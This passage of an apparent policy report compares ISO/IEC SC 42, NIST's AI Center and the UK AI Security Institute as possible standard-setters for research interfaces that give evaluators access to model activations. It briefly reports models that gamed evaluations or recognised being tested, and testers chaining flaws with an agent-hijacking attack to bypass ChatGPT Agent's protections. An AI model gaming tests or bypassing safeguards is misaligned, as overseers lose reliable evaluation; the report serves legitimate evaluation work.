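If 45 participating members all vote, a proposal needs 30 votes in favour. The enquiry and approval ballots are harder to pass because no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative. At most 11 countries can therefore vote against, so 34 must vote in favour. A vote of 33 to 12 fails even though 73% of the countries support the draft.

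The two-thirds rule matters only when countries outside the committee also vote. If 15 of them voted in favour, the draft would pass with 30 participating members for it and 15 against, since 15 is exactly a quarter of the 60 votes cast. A draft that would pass 34 to 11 among participating members would also fail if a single non-member voted against it, because 12 of the 46 votes, more than a quarter, would then be negative.

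Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. When many countries abstain, it therefore takes fewer negative votes to block a draft. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstain. If 15 of the 45 members abstained, eight negative votes would block the draft instead of 12. With today's 49 members and no abstentions, it would take 13.

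### How long it takes

The minimum voting and comment periods on the normal route total 38 weeks, assuming one committee draft and a 12-week proposal ballot. Drafting and answering comments take up the rest of the time. Roberts and Ziosi gave development times of 18, 24 or 36 months, but ISO (2026) has since replaced its separate development tracks with a single limit. The central office now cancels any project that doesn't reach the approval stage within 36 months of entering the work programme, though an International Standard can have one extension of up to 12 months. Preliminary work can take another 24 months before the proposal, so the rules allow a project to last about five and a half years without an extension.

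SC 42's own record is a better guide to how long a project usually takes. Each start date below is the month in which the committee approved the project or agreed to put it to a ballot, according to meeting summaries from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The publication dates come from the business plan.

| Document | Subject | Start | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 6254 | Explainability and interpretability | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 |
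| 42001 | AI management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
| 42005 | Impact assessment | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
| TS 12791 | Unwanted bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 |
| 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |
| TR 20226 | Environmental sustainability | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |

These six projects are not a random sample, and they exclude any the committee abandoned. Still, each took at least 33 months, and the slowest was the closest in subject to a research interface. ISO would probably have cancelled that project under the new limit.

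In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager left the ability to read activations off their list for a research API. A standards project that began that month would have finished in July 2026 at the fastest pace in the table. By then, evaluators were asking for access to activations. The drafters could have added it during the project, but a significant change in scope requires another two-thirds vote.

Later changes would also be slow, because a revision goes through the drafting and voting stages again, even if the committee starts it before the standard's five-year review. A maintenance agency could partly reduce this delay. The committee can propose one for a document that needs frequent changes, and the ISO and IEC management boards appoint this small group and can authorise it to update the text. The standard could define what a valid request for activations contains, and the agency could keep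 the list of places in a model from which an evaluator may read them. This would suit a format that changes every year, provided that evaluators had seats on the agency.

### Lighter documents and finished text from outside

SC 42 can also publish documents that need fewer votes, or adopt a finished text from another organisation. The table compares these routes for a committee of 45, assuming every participating member votes and nobody else does. It counts only the minimum voting and comment periods and excludes optional stages.

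| Route | Voting and comment periods | Votes needed to publish | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard, normal route | 38 weeks | 34 | Nothing |
| Technical specification | 20 weeks | 30 | The votes of countries outside the committee, and the second ballot on the text |
| Technical report | 8 weeks, after a decision to start | 23 | Any power to set requirements |
| Publicly Available Specification | 8 weeks | 23 | The same checks as a technical specification, and a two-thirds majority |
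| Adoption of an outside text as an International Standard | 16 weeks | 34 | The chance to amend the text |

A technical specification can contain requirements and is meant for subjects that are still developing, so it is the natural choice for the calls and data formats. But the rules allow competing technical specifications as long as none conflicts with an International Standard. Two incompatible formats for activations could therefore both carry the ISO/IEC name, which would defeat the purpose of having a standard. A technical specification may also save little time, since the two in SC 42's record took 36 and 59 months and ballots were never the main cause of delay.

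A technical report could describe how Charnock and colleagues, the RUSI taskforce and *Frontier AI Auditing* each define white-box access, but it could not prescribe one definition. The only technical report in the record took 33 months, as long as the fastest full standard.

The Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is for urgent needs. The committee can write one itself or take over a document that an outside organisation has already published. If it takes over an existing document, the chair can start the eight-week ballot without a prior vote. A PAS lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse. Competing PAS documents are also allowed.

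JTC 1 also used the name PAS for a separate route that let an approved outside organisation submit a finished specification to become a full International Standard. Open-source communities used this route for some of their specifications. In October, ISO and the IEC replaced it and the older fast-track procedure with a single adoption process. Under the new process, a national body, the secretariat or a category A liaison can propose an outside text with its owner's consent. The owner can also apply to submit its own texts, which adds an eight-week ballot on the organisation itself. Either way, the committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to begin, and then all national bodies vote on the text for 12 weeks.

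The process saves time because someone else has already drafted the text, but it gives the committee little say over the content. Suppose a group of developers submits an interface specification that contains the last-token rule. A country that dislikes the rule can only accept the whole document or vote against it. If the document passes, the chair can set technical comments aside for a future revision. If the chair decides that the text needs changing at once, the process ends, unless the submitter agreed at the outset to let the text move to the normal route. A committee that wants a standard soon therefore has a reason to take the text as it stands.

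The new process works on the same basic terms as the routes it replaced, so Roberts and Ziosi's warning that fast-track procedures make capture easier should still apply. The seriousness of the risk depends on who wrote the text. If evaluators and academics helped draft an open specification and several developers have already implemented it, a 12-week vote seems enough. If developers wrote the text among themselves, the vote would give international standing to a document that nobody else had a chance to amend. The owner can keep maintaining the text after adoption, but each revision must go through adoption again.

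### What SC 42 is working on

SC 42's business plan lists no project on research interfaces or on outside access to model internals. The plan covers the year to September 2025, when the committee had published 40 documents and had another 61 projects under way. The committee's new areas of work include AI incident reporting, the resilience of AI systems, and guidance for applications of generative AI.

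The closest current work is ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems that SC 42 is writing with JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee. Over the next three years, the group plans an introduction and a part on testing systems that do not keep learning after release. A part on the capabilities of AI testing tools is at least five years off. The roadmap has no part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, but it is not a full list of the series because it omits parts 2, 3 and 7. Even a standard on red teaming might not help, because it could describe how to attack a system through prompts without giving testers any right to look inside it.

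TS 6254, the explainability document that took 59 months, describes methods for explaining a model's behaviour and gives guidance on when they apply. This is useful to someone who already has the model's activations, but an evaluator's first problem is getting access to them.

The most promising opportunity is in terminology. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic concepts of AI, and Roberts and Ziosi report that SC 42 is updating it with terms for advanced AI. Definitions of "activations", "grey-box access" and "white-box access" would fit in that update.

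### Who writes the drafts

The one-country, one-vote rule limits what a single company can do in a ballot. To block a final draft, a developer would need to persuade 12 national bodies to vote against it, or eight if 15 others abstained. That seems hard for one company, but less so for several with a shared interest. A company can have more effect earlier, when the working group is drafting, if it places experts on several national committees, as Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described. Its employees on five national committees could supply the experts from five countries that a new project needs. The rules let a committee cap the number of experts from each country but don't cap the number from the same employer.

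It is hard to tell how common this is. Roberts and Ziosi do not name the companies or say how many committees they sat on, and the allegation comes from interviews with people who may have interests of their own. They do cite earlier research which found that corporate participants outweigh those from civil society and universities. The business plan reports hundreds of experts but does not list their employers, and it lists the committee's officers by country. Neither source counts the corporate members of SC 42 or of its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Anyone considering SC 42 for this job should ask the national bodies who employs the experts in the relevant working group, and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

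A different problem is that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies do not take part in formal standards work. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that these companies have no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn the procedures. Their absence makes them less likely to steer the text, but it also leaves the working group without the engineers who know what an interface would cost to run. Companies may also feel little obligation to adopt a standard they had no part in writing.

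There is some evidence that a frontier developer will adopt an ISO/IEC standard. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one of the companies using ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. But a company can comply with that standard without changing its serving software or showing anyone its model's activations.

### Whether the standing justifies the cost

SC 42's main advantage is that governments already recognise its parent organisations. National bodies can adopt an ISO/IEC standard as their own, and regulators can then refer to it. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are adopting some ISO/IEC standards to support the AI Act, but Roberts and Ziosi note that others proved inadequate. SC 42's approval would therefore make it easier for a law to cite an interface standard, but would not guarantee that one does. The advantage in trade law is weaker still, because the WTO rule may not cover research interfaces.

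However, ISO and the IEC earn royalties from their standards and keep most of them behind a paywall. Fort objects that this limits who can benefit from them. The objection is stronger for an interface than for a management standard, which is mainly useful to companies that can afford it. Academics, including doctoral students, would write much of the software that calls a research interface, and they would need to read the specification to do so.

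Two things could ease the problem. In April 2023, SC 42 backed a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free, which sets a useful precedent for making a shared vocabulary free. An outside organisation whose text is adopted also keeps the copyright in its original, so it could presumably go on publishing that version free of charge.

Taking part mostly requires time rather than money. Hosts aren't allowed to charge for meetings, and about half of the participants in SC 42's plenary meetings attend online. But one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A small evaluator could therefore lose a researcher's attention for over a year before having much effect on a draft, whereas a large company can hire someone who already knows the procedures.

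Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies like ISO should standardise well-established matters and leave detailed technical specifications to more agile partners, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia. SC 42's record supports the same conclusion for research interfaces. Its process suits a vocabulary, which can wait three years and gains a lot from the agreement of 49 countries. The calls and data formats are needed sooner, and few of those countries have anyone who could test them. Another body would have to write that specification, which SC 42 could adopt once several developers had implemented it and evaluators had used it.

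## NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical guidance, usually works faster than SC 42. It houses a small team that tests frontier models before their release. This section calls that team the Center because its full name has changed twice since 2025.

Companies may ignore NIST's guidance unless a law, a contract or another agency makes it binding. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to act or penalise it for refusing. NIST staff write a draft, anyone may comment, and NIST decides which comments to accept. Countries do not vote on the text, as they do at ISO. The drafts and the final text are free to read.

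This process is open, but it doesn't guarantee balance or consensus, which are also among the five attributes in Circular A-119. An evaluator who disliked a rule limiting access to activations to the last token could object to the draft but not vote on it. A NIST guideline on research interfaces would therefore be a specification rather than a standard, no matter how many developers followed it.

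### From request for information to final text

The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to handling the risks of AI, went through every stage of the process:

- 29 July 2021: a request for information, which asked the public what the framework should cover
- December 2021: a concept paper
- 17 March 2022: a first full draft
- 18 August 2022: a second draft
- 26 January 2023: the final text

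The framework took 18 months, a little over half as long as the fastest SC 42 project examined earlier. However, Congress had ordered NIST to write it, and it sets out aims and activities, not anything as exact as a data format.

Work without such an order can take longer. The Center published draft guidelines on managing the misuse of models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. A list of the Center's publications from NIST, which runs to spring 2026, includes the second draft but no final version. A newer document is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is the help a model gives its user.)

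For a research interface, NIST could use the request for information to ask developers what it costs to export activations and to ask evaluators which layers they need. It could then propose a number format and a way to count layers in the first draft. Developers and evaluators would have about three months to find faults in the draft if NIST allowed as much time as it has for the uplift draft.

NIST can also pass its work to a consensus body. In 2025 it began a "zero drafts" pilot, in which NIST staff collect suggestions from the public, write as complete a text as they can, and submit it to a standards organisation led by the private sector. The organisation's members can then change any of it. NIST's first list of possible subjects included testing and evaluation, as well as concepts and terminology for AI system designs.

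A vocabulary for model internals and access levels would fit that last subject. The US national body could submit a draft of it to SC 42, which requires a first draft or an outline with each new proposal. This could shorten the drafting stage, but the proposal would still have to go through every ballot. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (May 2026), NIST's standards lead, Jesse Dunietz, said the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems, let alone agents.

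### From safety institute to Center

The Center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its job was to develop tests and guidelines for safe AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST (2025), the Center would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

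In autumn 2026 the Center took its present name, which is also the title of NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that page, the Center is to help write security guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluators. It also evaluates "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign AI systems. The listed duties do not include giving outside researchers access to models.

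### What the agreements cover

| Partner | Announced | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on evaluation |
| Scale AI, a data and testing company | February 2025 | Joint research and development, which has produced a benchmark |
| General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies | March 2026 | Methods for evaluating the AI that agencies buy and use |
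| OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software | March 2026 | Research on evaluations in which the model, data or test stays confidential |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release, and targeted research |

The first and last rows are the testing agreements that NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to the second announcement, the Center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Neither announcement mentions activations, gradients or weights.

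The companies give more detail. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the Center and its British counterpart:

- versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded
- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet deployed
- documents on how the safeguards work and where they had failed
- the scores that its safety classifiers assigned during testing

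On Charnock and colleagues' scale, the unprotected models belong to AL1, and the classifier scores correspond to one item in AL2. The list includes neither fine-tuning by the testers nor any view of activations. Anthropic also doesn't specify which items it gave each government.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) distinguishes the Center's access from the British institute's. According to the post, the Center received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The post lists more special access for the British institute, including access to the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors.

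None of these public documents shows that the Center can study a closed model's internals. The agreements could still allow it, because NIST's announcements are only summaries and the May agreements include research as well as testing. Anyone who would choose the Center for its access should ask NIST whether any agreement covers activations and whether anyone has used that right.

A June 2026 executive order created another voluntary route. Developers may give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to the law firm MoFo's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Another law firm, DWT (2026), says the assessments may build on the Center's evaluations and that access comes with nondisclosure requirements.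 The order may therefore bring the Center more models to test, but it gives a security agency a central decision and does little for academics who want to publish.

The agreement with OpenMined, whose software ran the double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is more relevant to research interfaces. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards. If the Center used it to specify how an evaluator submits a probe and to limit what the developer may see, that would cover part of the security job. The announcement's examples, however, are about measuring AI's effect on productivity and the workforce.

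The GSA agreement could matter because it connects the Center to federal purchasing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes guidelines for assessing AI before agencies deploy it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. Nothing in it requires suppliers to open their models to outsiders. But if the GSA made a research interface a condition of sale, a developer that refused to provide one would lose government customers, a stronger penalty than any standards committee can impose.

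### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The best test of how NIST would handle a research interface is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the Center launched on 17 February 2026. It also concerns interfaces, in this case the ones through which AI agents reach email, calendars, shops and other software. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars:

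1. helping industry to lead the development of agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
2. supporting open-source protocols that a community of programmers develops and maintains
3. research on the security and identity of agents

NIST proposes to bring people together, support open-source work and do research that others can build on, rather than write the protocols itself. That is a sensible plan for agents, because companies whose agents can't connect to other software will lose customers, which gives industry its own reason to agree on protocols. Companies don't have that incentive for a research interface, so under the first pillar the drafting would be done by companies with little reason to want one. The second pillar is a better fit, because evaluators and academics could write and test the software themselves.

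The Initiative began with consultation. Comments on agent security were due on 9 March, and comments on a paper about agent identity were due on 2 April. Listening sessions on barriers to adoption were to follow. The first deadline came 20 days after the launch, although NIST had issued the request in January. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, told clients that early participants might help shape the standards before those standards influenced purchasing and supervision. Companies whose lawyers watch for such notices have an advantage over a university laboratory that hears of them late.

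Later publications on agents came more slowly. On 27 October NIST posted Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second in a series of blog posts on agent identity. The same month, the Center, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It gives developers ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions, and its introduction doesn't mention the Initiative. Both documents offer advice rather than a protocol that a programmer could implement.

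The table compares the identity work with two other recent NIST projects.

| Work | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on an AI incident workshop | Workshop on 14 May 2026 | Report out by 2 November 2026 | Less than 6 months |
| Agent identity | Comments closed on 2 April 2026 | Second blog post on 27 October 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Chemistry benchmark with Scale | Agreement announced in February 2025 | Benchmark published on 28 October 2026 | 20 months |

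These times are only a rough guide because the kinds of work differ, but NIST seems able to summarise a discussion within six months and to need far longer to produce a usable test. An activation format would be more like the benchmark, because someone would have to build it and try it on real models.

### What the Center could contribute

The Center's staff have technical skill that most standards committees lack. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes a team of specialists in machine learning and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's account independently supports this description. The team found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent and got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business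 day of the report.

That record is most relevant to the security job. People who have broken into a developer's system should be good at judging whether an interface would leak weights or let one user read another's prompts. The record is weaker evidence that they could design the interface's calls, since attacking a product is different work from running the software that serves a very large model. NIST's encryption standards, however, are precise enough to program from, and NIST runs a programme that checks whether products implement them correctly. A research interface would need a similar conformance test.

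The Center also has working relationships with five leading developers, including OpenAI, which has largely stayed out of formal standards work. The Center's testers could therefore ask a developer's engineers how their serving software handles activations, and would have some basis for judging the answer, though less than if they had studied activations on those servers themselves.

NIST can also bring many other people into the discussion. More than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended its May workshop on incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST runs a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, and a seventh on research interfaces would be a small addition. The Center is linked to other governments through the international network of similar institutes.

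### Dependence on the companies it tests

One objection is that the Center would be developing measures together with the companies it measures. Its mission makes it industry's point of contact, the agent standards are to be "industry-led", and every testing agreement is voluntary. A developer that disliked a draft interface could give the Center less access to its next model. The Center would then have to choose between a strong specification and the access it needs for its evaluations.

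Its work with Scale shows how to limit the problem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, DualChem, which has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale builds testing tools for private companies as well as governments, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. But the government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The partnership published this result although it was unwelcome to developers.

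One benchmark doesn't show that the Center could resist pressure over an interface, which would burden developers more. The Center could reduce the risk of giving in by having evaluators and academics write the first draft, publishing developers' objections, and asking for evidence that others can check. NIST's comment process already allows much of this, but the Center isn't required to do it.

### Political direction

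The Center is also open to pressure from the administration. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, cites two former officials who said anonymously that officials at the Center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the story fear the White House could soften the Center's findings to please industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

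NIST's documents provide firmer evidence of political direction. President Trump wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter on the point during a nationwide grounding of flights. NIST has adopted the term. Its main page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now called *Super intelligence*, and the October incident guide defines "SI agents" as systems that combine a generative model with software that lets it use tools, which the rest of the field calls AI agents.

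The change affects shared vocabulary, which is one of the four jobs in standardizing a research interface, but it does not affect any measurement. ISO/IEC 22989 uses the older term, so a glossary from the Center would now have to be translated before SC 42 could use it. The episode also shows that a president's preference can change NIST's technical language within weeks.

Publication is a more serious concern. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the Center had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain models performed. The Center has not stopped publishing entirely. The incident guide, the benchmark and the uplift draft came out in October and November, but they give general methods or come from a partner. If the Center ran an interface trial and withheld the results for a named developer, outsiders could not tell whether that developer's interface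 worked.

Foreign governments have a further reason for doubt, because the Center's mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. The European Union asks developers, in its Code of Practice, to give evaluators appropriate access, and it might reasonably see an American specification as an attempt to set the limits of that access. A zero draft sent to SC 42 would ease this concern, because other countries could change the text.

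The administration is in litigation with Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. None of the documents above shows that the Center has treated Anthropic differently from other developers. Anthropic would still have good reason to worry about a specification that let a government body read session logs or hold its models' activations. Its competitors might also see an advantage in rules that were hardest for Anthropic to meet. The Center could largely avoid these problems by specifying an interface that developers run on their own servers and independent evaluators test.

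### Money, leadership and legal basis

The Associated Press reports that the Center, which it calls "tiny," receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has lost staff. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, also thinks the British institute has more overall capacity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Writing an interface specification would take time from the few specialists who test new models, which developers release often.

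The Center has no permanent director either. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running the Center as well as NIST.

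Congress established NIST by law, but the Center grew out of an executive order and a Commerce secretary's decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said in 2025 that lawmakers needed to give the Center enough resources and authority. OpenAI has since asked for federal legislation that would strengthen the Center and put the federal government in charge of testing the most advanced systems. OpenAI's support is a good sign for adoption, though a company may also prefer one federal tester to many state ones.

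Until Congress acts, the Center is better placed to write a first version of an interface's security rules than to maintain the whole specification. Developers would have to change their serving software to follow the specification, and evaluators would build their tools around it for years. Developers and evaluators therefore need a maintainer that will outlast the next change of Commerce secretary.

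## The UK AI Security Institute and its open tools

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the government, has no formal role in setting standards, but it has published working code for part of a research interface. It began testing frontier models in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

If many evaluators write their tests for one published program, developers that want those tests to run have a reason to make their models work with it. The program's names and formats then become a de facto standard, meaning one established by common use without formal approval.

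### Inspect

Inspect is the Institute's framework for building and running evaluations. The Institute wrote it for its own tests and for other evaluators, and made the code public in 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that controls how the model works through them, and a scorer that grades the results. The solver can prompt the model for a single answer, run a long conversation, or give the model tools and let it act as an agent.

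A separate component, the model provider, connects the test to a particular model. An evaluator can therefore run the same test on Developer A's model and Developer B's by changing only the provider. A research interface's calls would fit naturally into this component.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use Inspect, but they don't say how many organisations use it or how heavily. They think it could become the established standard for public bodies, non-profits, testing firms and developers if the government keeps supporting it. They also expect it to give British firms a distinct advantage, because those firms could hire people trained on the same tools and work with the team that maintains them. Other governments might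 see that advantage as a reason for caution.

Wide use of Inspect is also weak evidence about access to model internals, because the Institute built the framework mainly for tests that exchange text with a model. A newer tool extends Inspect to activations.

### How vLLM-Lens handles a request

vLLM-Lens is the Institute's add-on for vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models for many users at once. The package's documentation, *vLLM-lens* (Cooney, 2026), explains how it works. Suppose the evaluator with 1,000 prompts wants the activations at layer 40 of a model running on vLLM.

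1. The evaluator's program sends each prompt as an ordinary request for text, with an extra argument that lists the layers it wants. It can limit the reply to one token, because it wants activations for the prompt and has no use for an answer.
2. The add-on intercepts the request, takes out the extra argument, and attaches hooks to the model if they are not already in place.
3. To save time, vLLM processes tokens from many requests together. The add-on looks up which tokens belong to which request and copies activations only for the evaluator's tokens.
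4. It moves the copies from the graphics chips (GPUs) to the computer's main memory and compresses them without losing any precision.
5. Before the reply goes out, the add-on collects the copies, discards any for surplus tokens, and attaches the rest. Inspect decodes them and stores them alongside the text.

An evaluator can change activations the same way, by passing a steering vector in the extra argument. The hooks add this list of numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The evaluator specifies the layer, the strength and, optionally, the token positions. Because the hooks change activations only for that request's tokens, one user can steer the model while another gets normal answers from the same batch.

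If Developers A and B both ran this code, their files would agree on several points that had made them incompatible. "Activations" would mean the residual stream, both would count layers the same way, and the numbers would use the same encoding. The Institute settled these questions by writing the software. But the code can't stop a developer from adding hidden instructions to a prompt or switching to a quantized copy of the model, and it doesn't control how long anyone keeps the logs.

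The tool is limited to the residual stream. An evaluator who wants the outputs of individual neurons or the attention patterns would have to add hooks to the source code. The documentation suggests an AI coding agent could do this. The limit seems acceptable for a first specification, because many probes and most steering methods work on the residual stream.

Developers of closed models would face other difficulties. A company that serves its models with in-house software couldn't install the add-on and would have to write its own code to answer the same calls. The reply also includes the activations, which a developer that bans their export would not allow. Keeping users separate depends on tracking correctly where each request ends, and a mistake could send one user's activations to another. A cautious developer would therefore probably give evaluators their own copy of the model.

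### Speed on small and large models

The developers compared vLLM-Lens with three alternatives. Each tool ran OPT-30B, an open model from Facebook with 30 billion parameters (weights), to generate 1,000 replies to prompts from a public dataset, and extracted one layer of the residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for running open models. It was 10.6 times faster than the then-current vLLM version of nnsight and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, both from open-source communities.

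The developers of vLLM-Lens were testing their own tool, and they acknowledge that the comparison may have favoured it because they ran everything on the computing cluster for which they had tuned it. They also note that they did not test nnsight's ability to run experiments on remote machines. In a provisional test, a forthcoming version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. However, the developers think the benchmark may understate their tool's advantage in a realistic audit, where an evaluator mixes probes, steering and ordinary questions.

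Performance on very large models matters more for a research interface. The developers cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found that the open model GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 recognised when it was being tested, but did not find these behaviours in smaller models. The table shows how long vLLM-Lens took to run three lie-detection probes on 371 examples, using machines with four GPUs each.

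| Model | Parameters | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT OSS | 120 billion | 1 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 5 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 min 26 s |

The Institute's staff have made activation capture work on trillion-parameter models spread over several machines. This is good evidence of competence, and few standards committees have members who have done the same.

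It is less clear how much the tool would slow down a developer's system. The tool's developers found it only about 20% slower than vLLM without any extraction, whereas in McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings the hooked run took three and a half times as long. The models and workloads differed. The slowdown was probably smaller in the tool developers' benchmark because it processed many prompts together, which keeps the GPUs busy and makes the delay between instructions matter less. If so, a developer could limit the slowdown by running evaluators' requests in large batches.

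### The trial inside confidential hardware

The think tank Pour Demain used eight Nvidia H200 GPUs for its trial of vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) had already examined how outsiders might study a model's internals securely, and Tlaie later led Pour Demain's work on the trial. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an added running time of 33 to 38%, but they label only the 33% result as GLM-5.1's in their detailed figures.

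Those figures also separate the effect of the hooks from the effect of the way the model has to run.

| How the model ran | Unprotected | Protected | Added by protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, replaying recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| With recording off and no add-on | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| With recording off and vLLM-Lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Most of the slowdown comes from switching off recording, and it occurs even with no hooks attached. Confidential hardware leaves the GPU's arithmetic at full speed but encrypts traffic between the GPU and the computer's main processor. With recording off, the processor must send hundreds of instructions per token instead of one, and each crosses the encrypted link. The hooks add about five percentage points.

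A developer would face both slowdowns together, since the protected run with hooks took 4.9 times as long as an ordinary unprotected run. Keeping recording on for the layers nobody is studying should reduce both.

These percentages come from a company that sells confidential computing, and they may not hold on newer machines. Two weeks later Tinfoil (2026) published measurements for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200's.

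OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot in which staff from the Institute and Anthropic ran a biology dataset hosted by the Institute against a model inside protected hardware. Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own, so the pilot tested the method without risking any of the company's secrets.

### Access by agreement

The Institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, according to an August 2026 overview written by a holder of a Google policy fellowship and published by the think tank CEPA. It had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and the total is presumably higher now.

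The fullest public statement of the access it wants dates from 2024. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it asked for:

- a version of the model without safety training, alongside the version for release
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off
- fine-tuning through an API
- regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators
- enough time for testing, and guarantees that the company won't log the tests

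Most of this falls within AL1 and AL2 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. The list doesn't mention activations or gradients. Bucknall and Trager also left activations off their list the year before, so the omission doesn't necessarily reflect caution about upsetting developers. But a body that wants to set the standard for research interfaces should now publish a newer list.

The Institute can't force anyone to meet its requests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models. The committee lists the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework.

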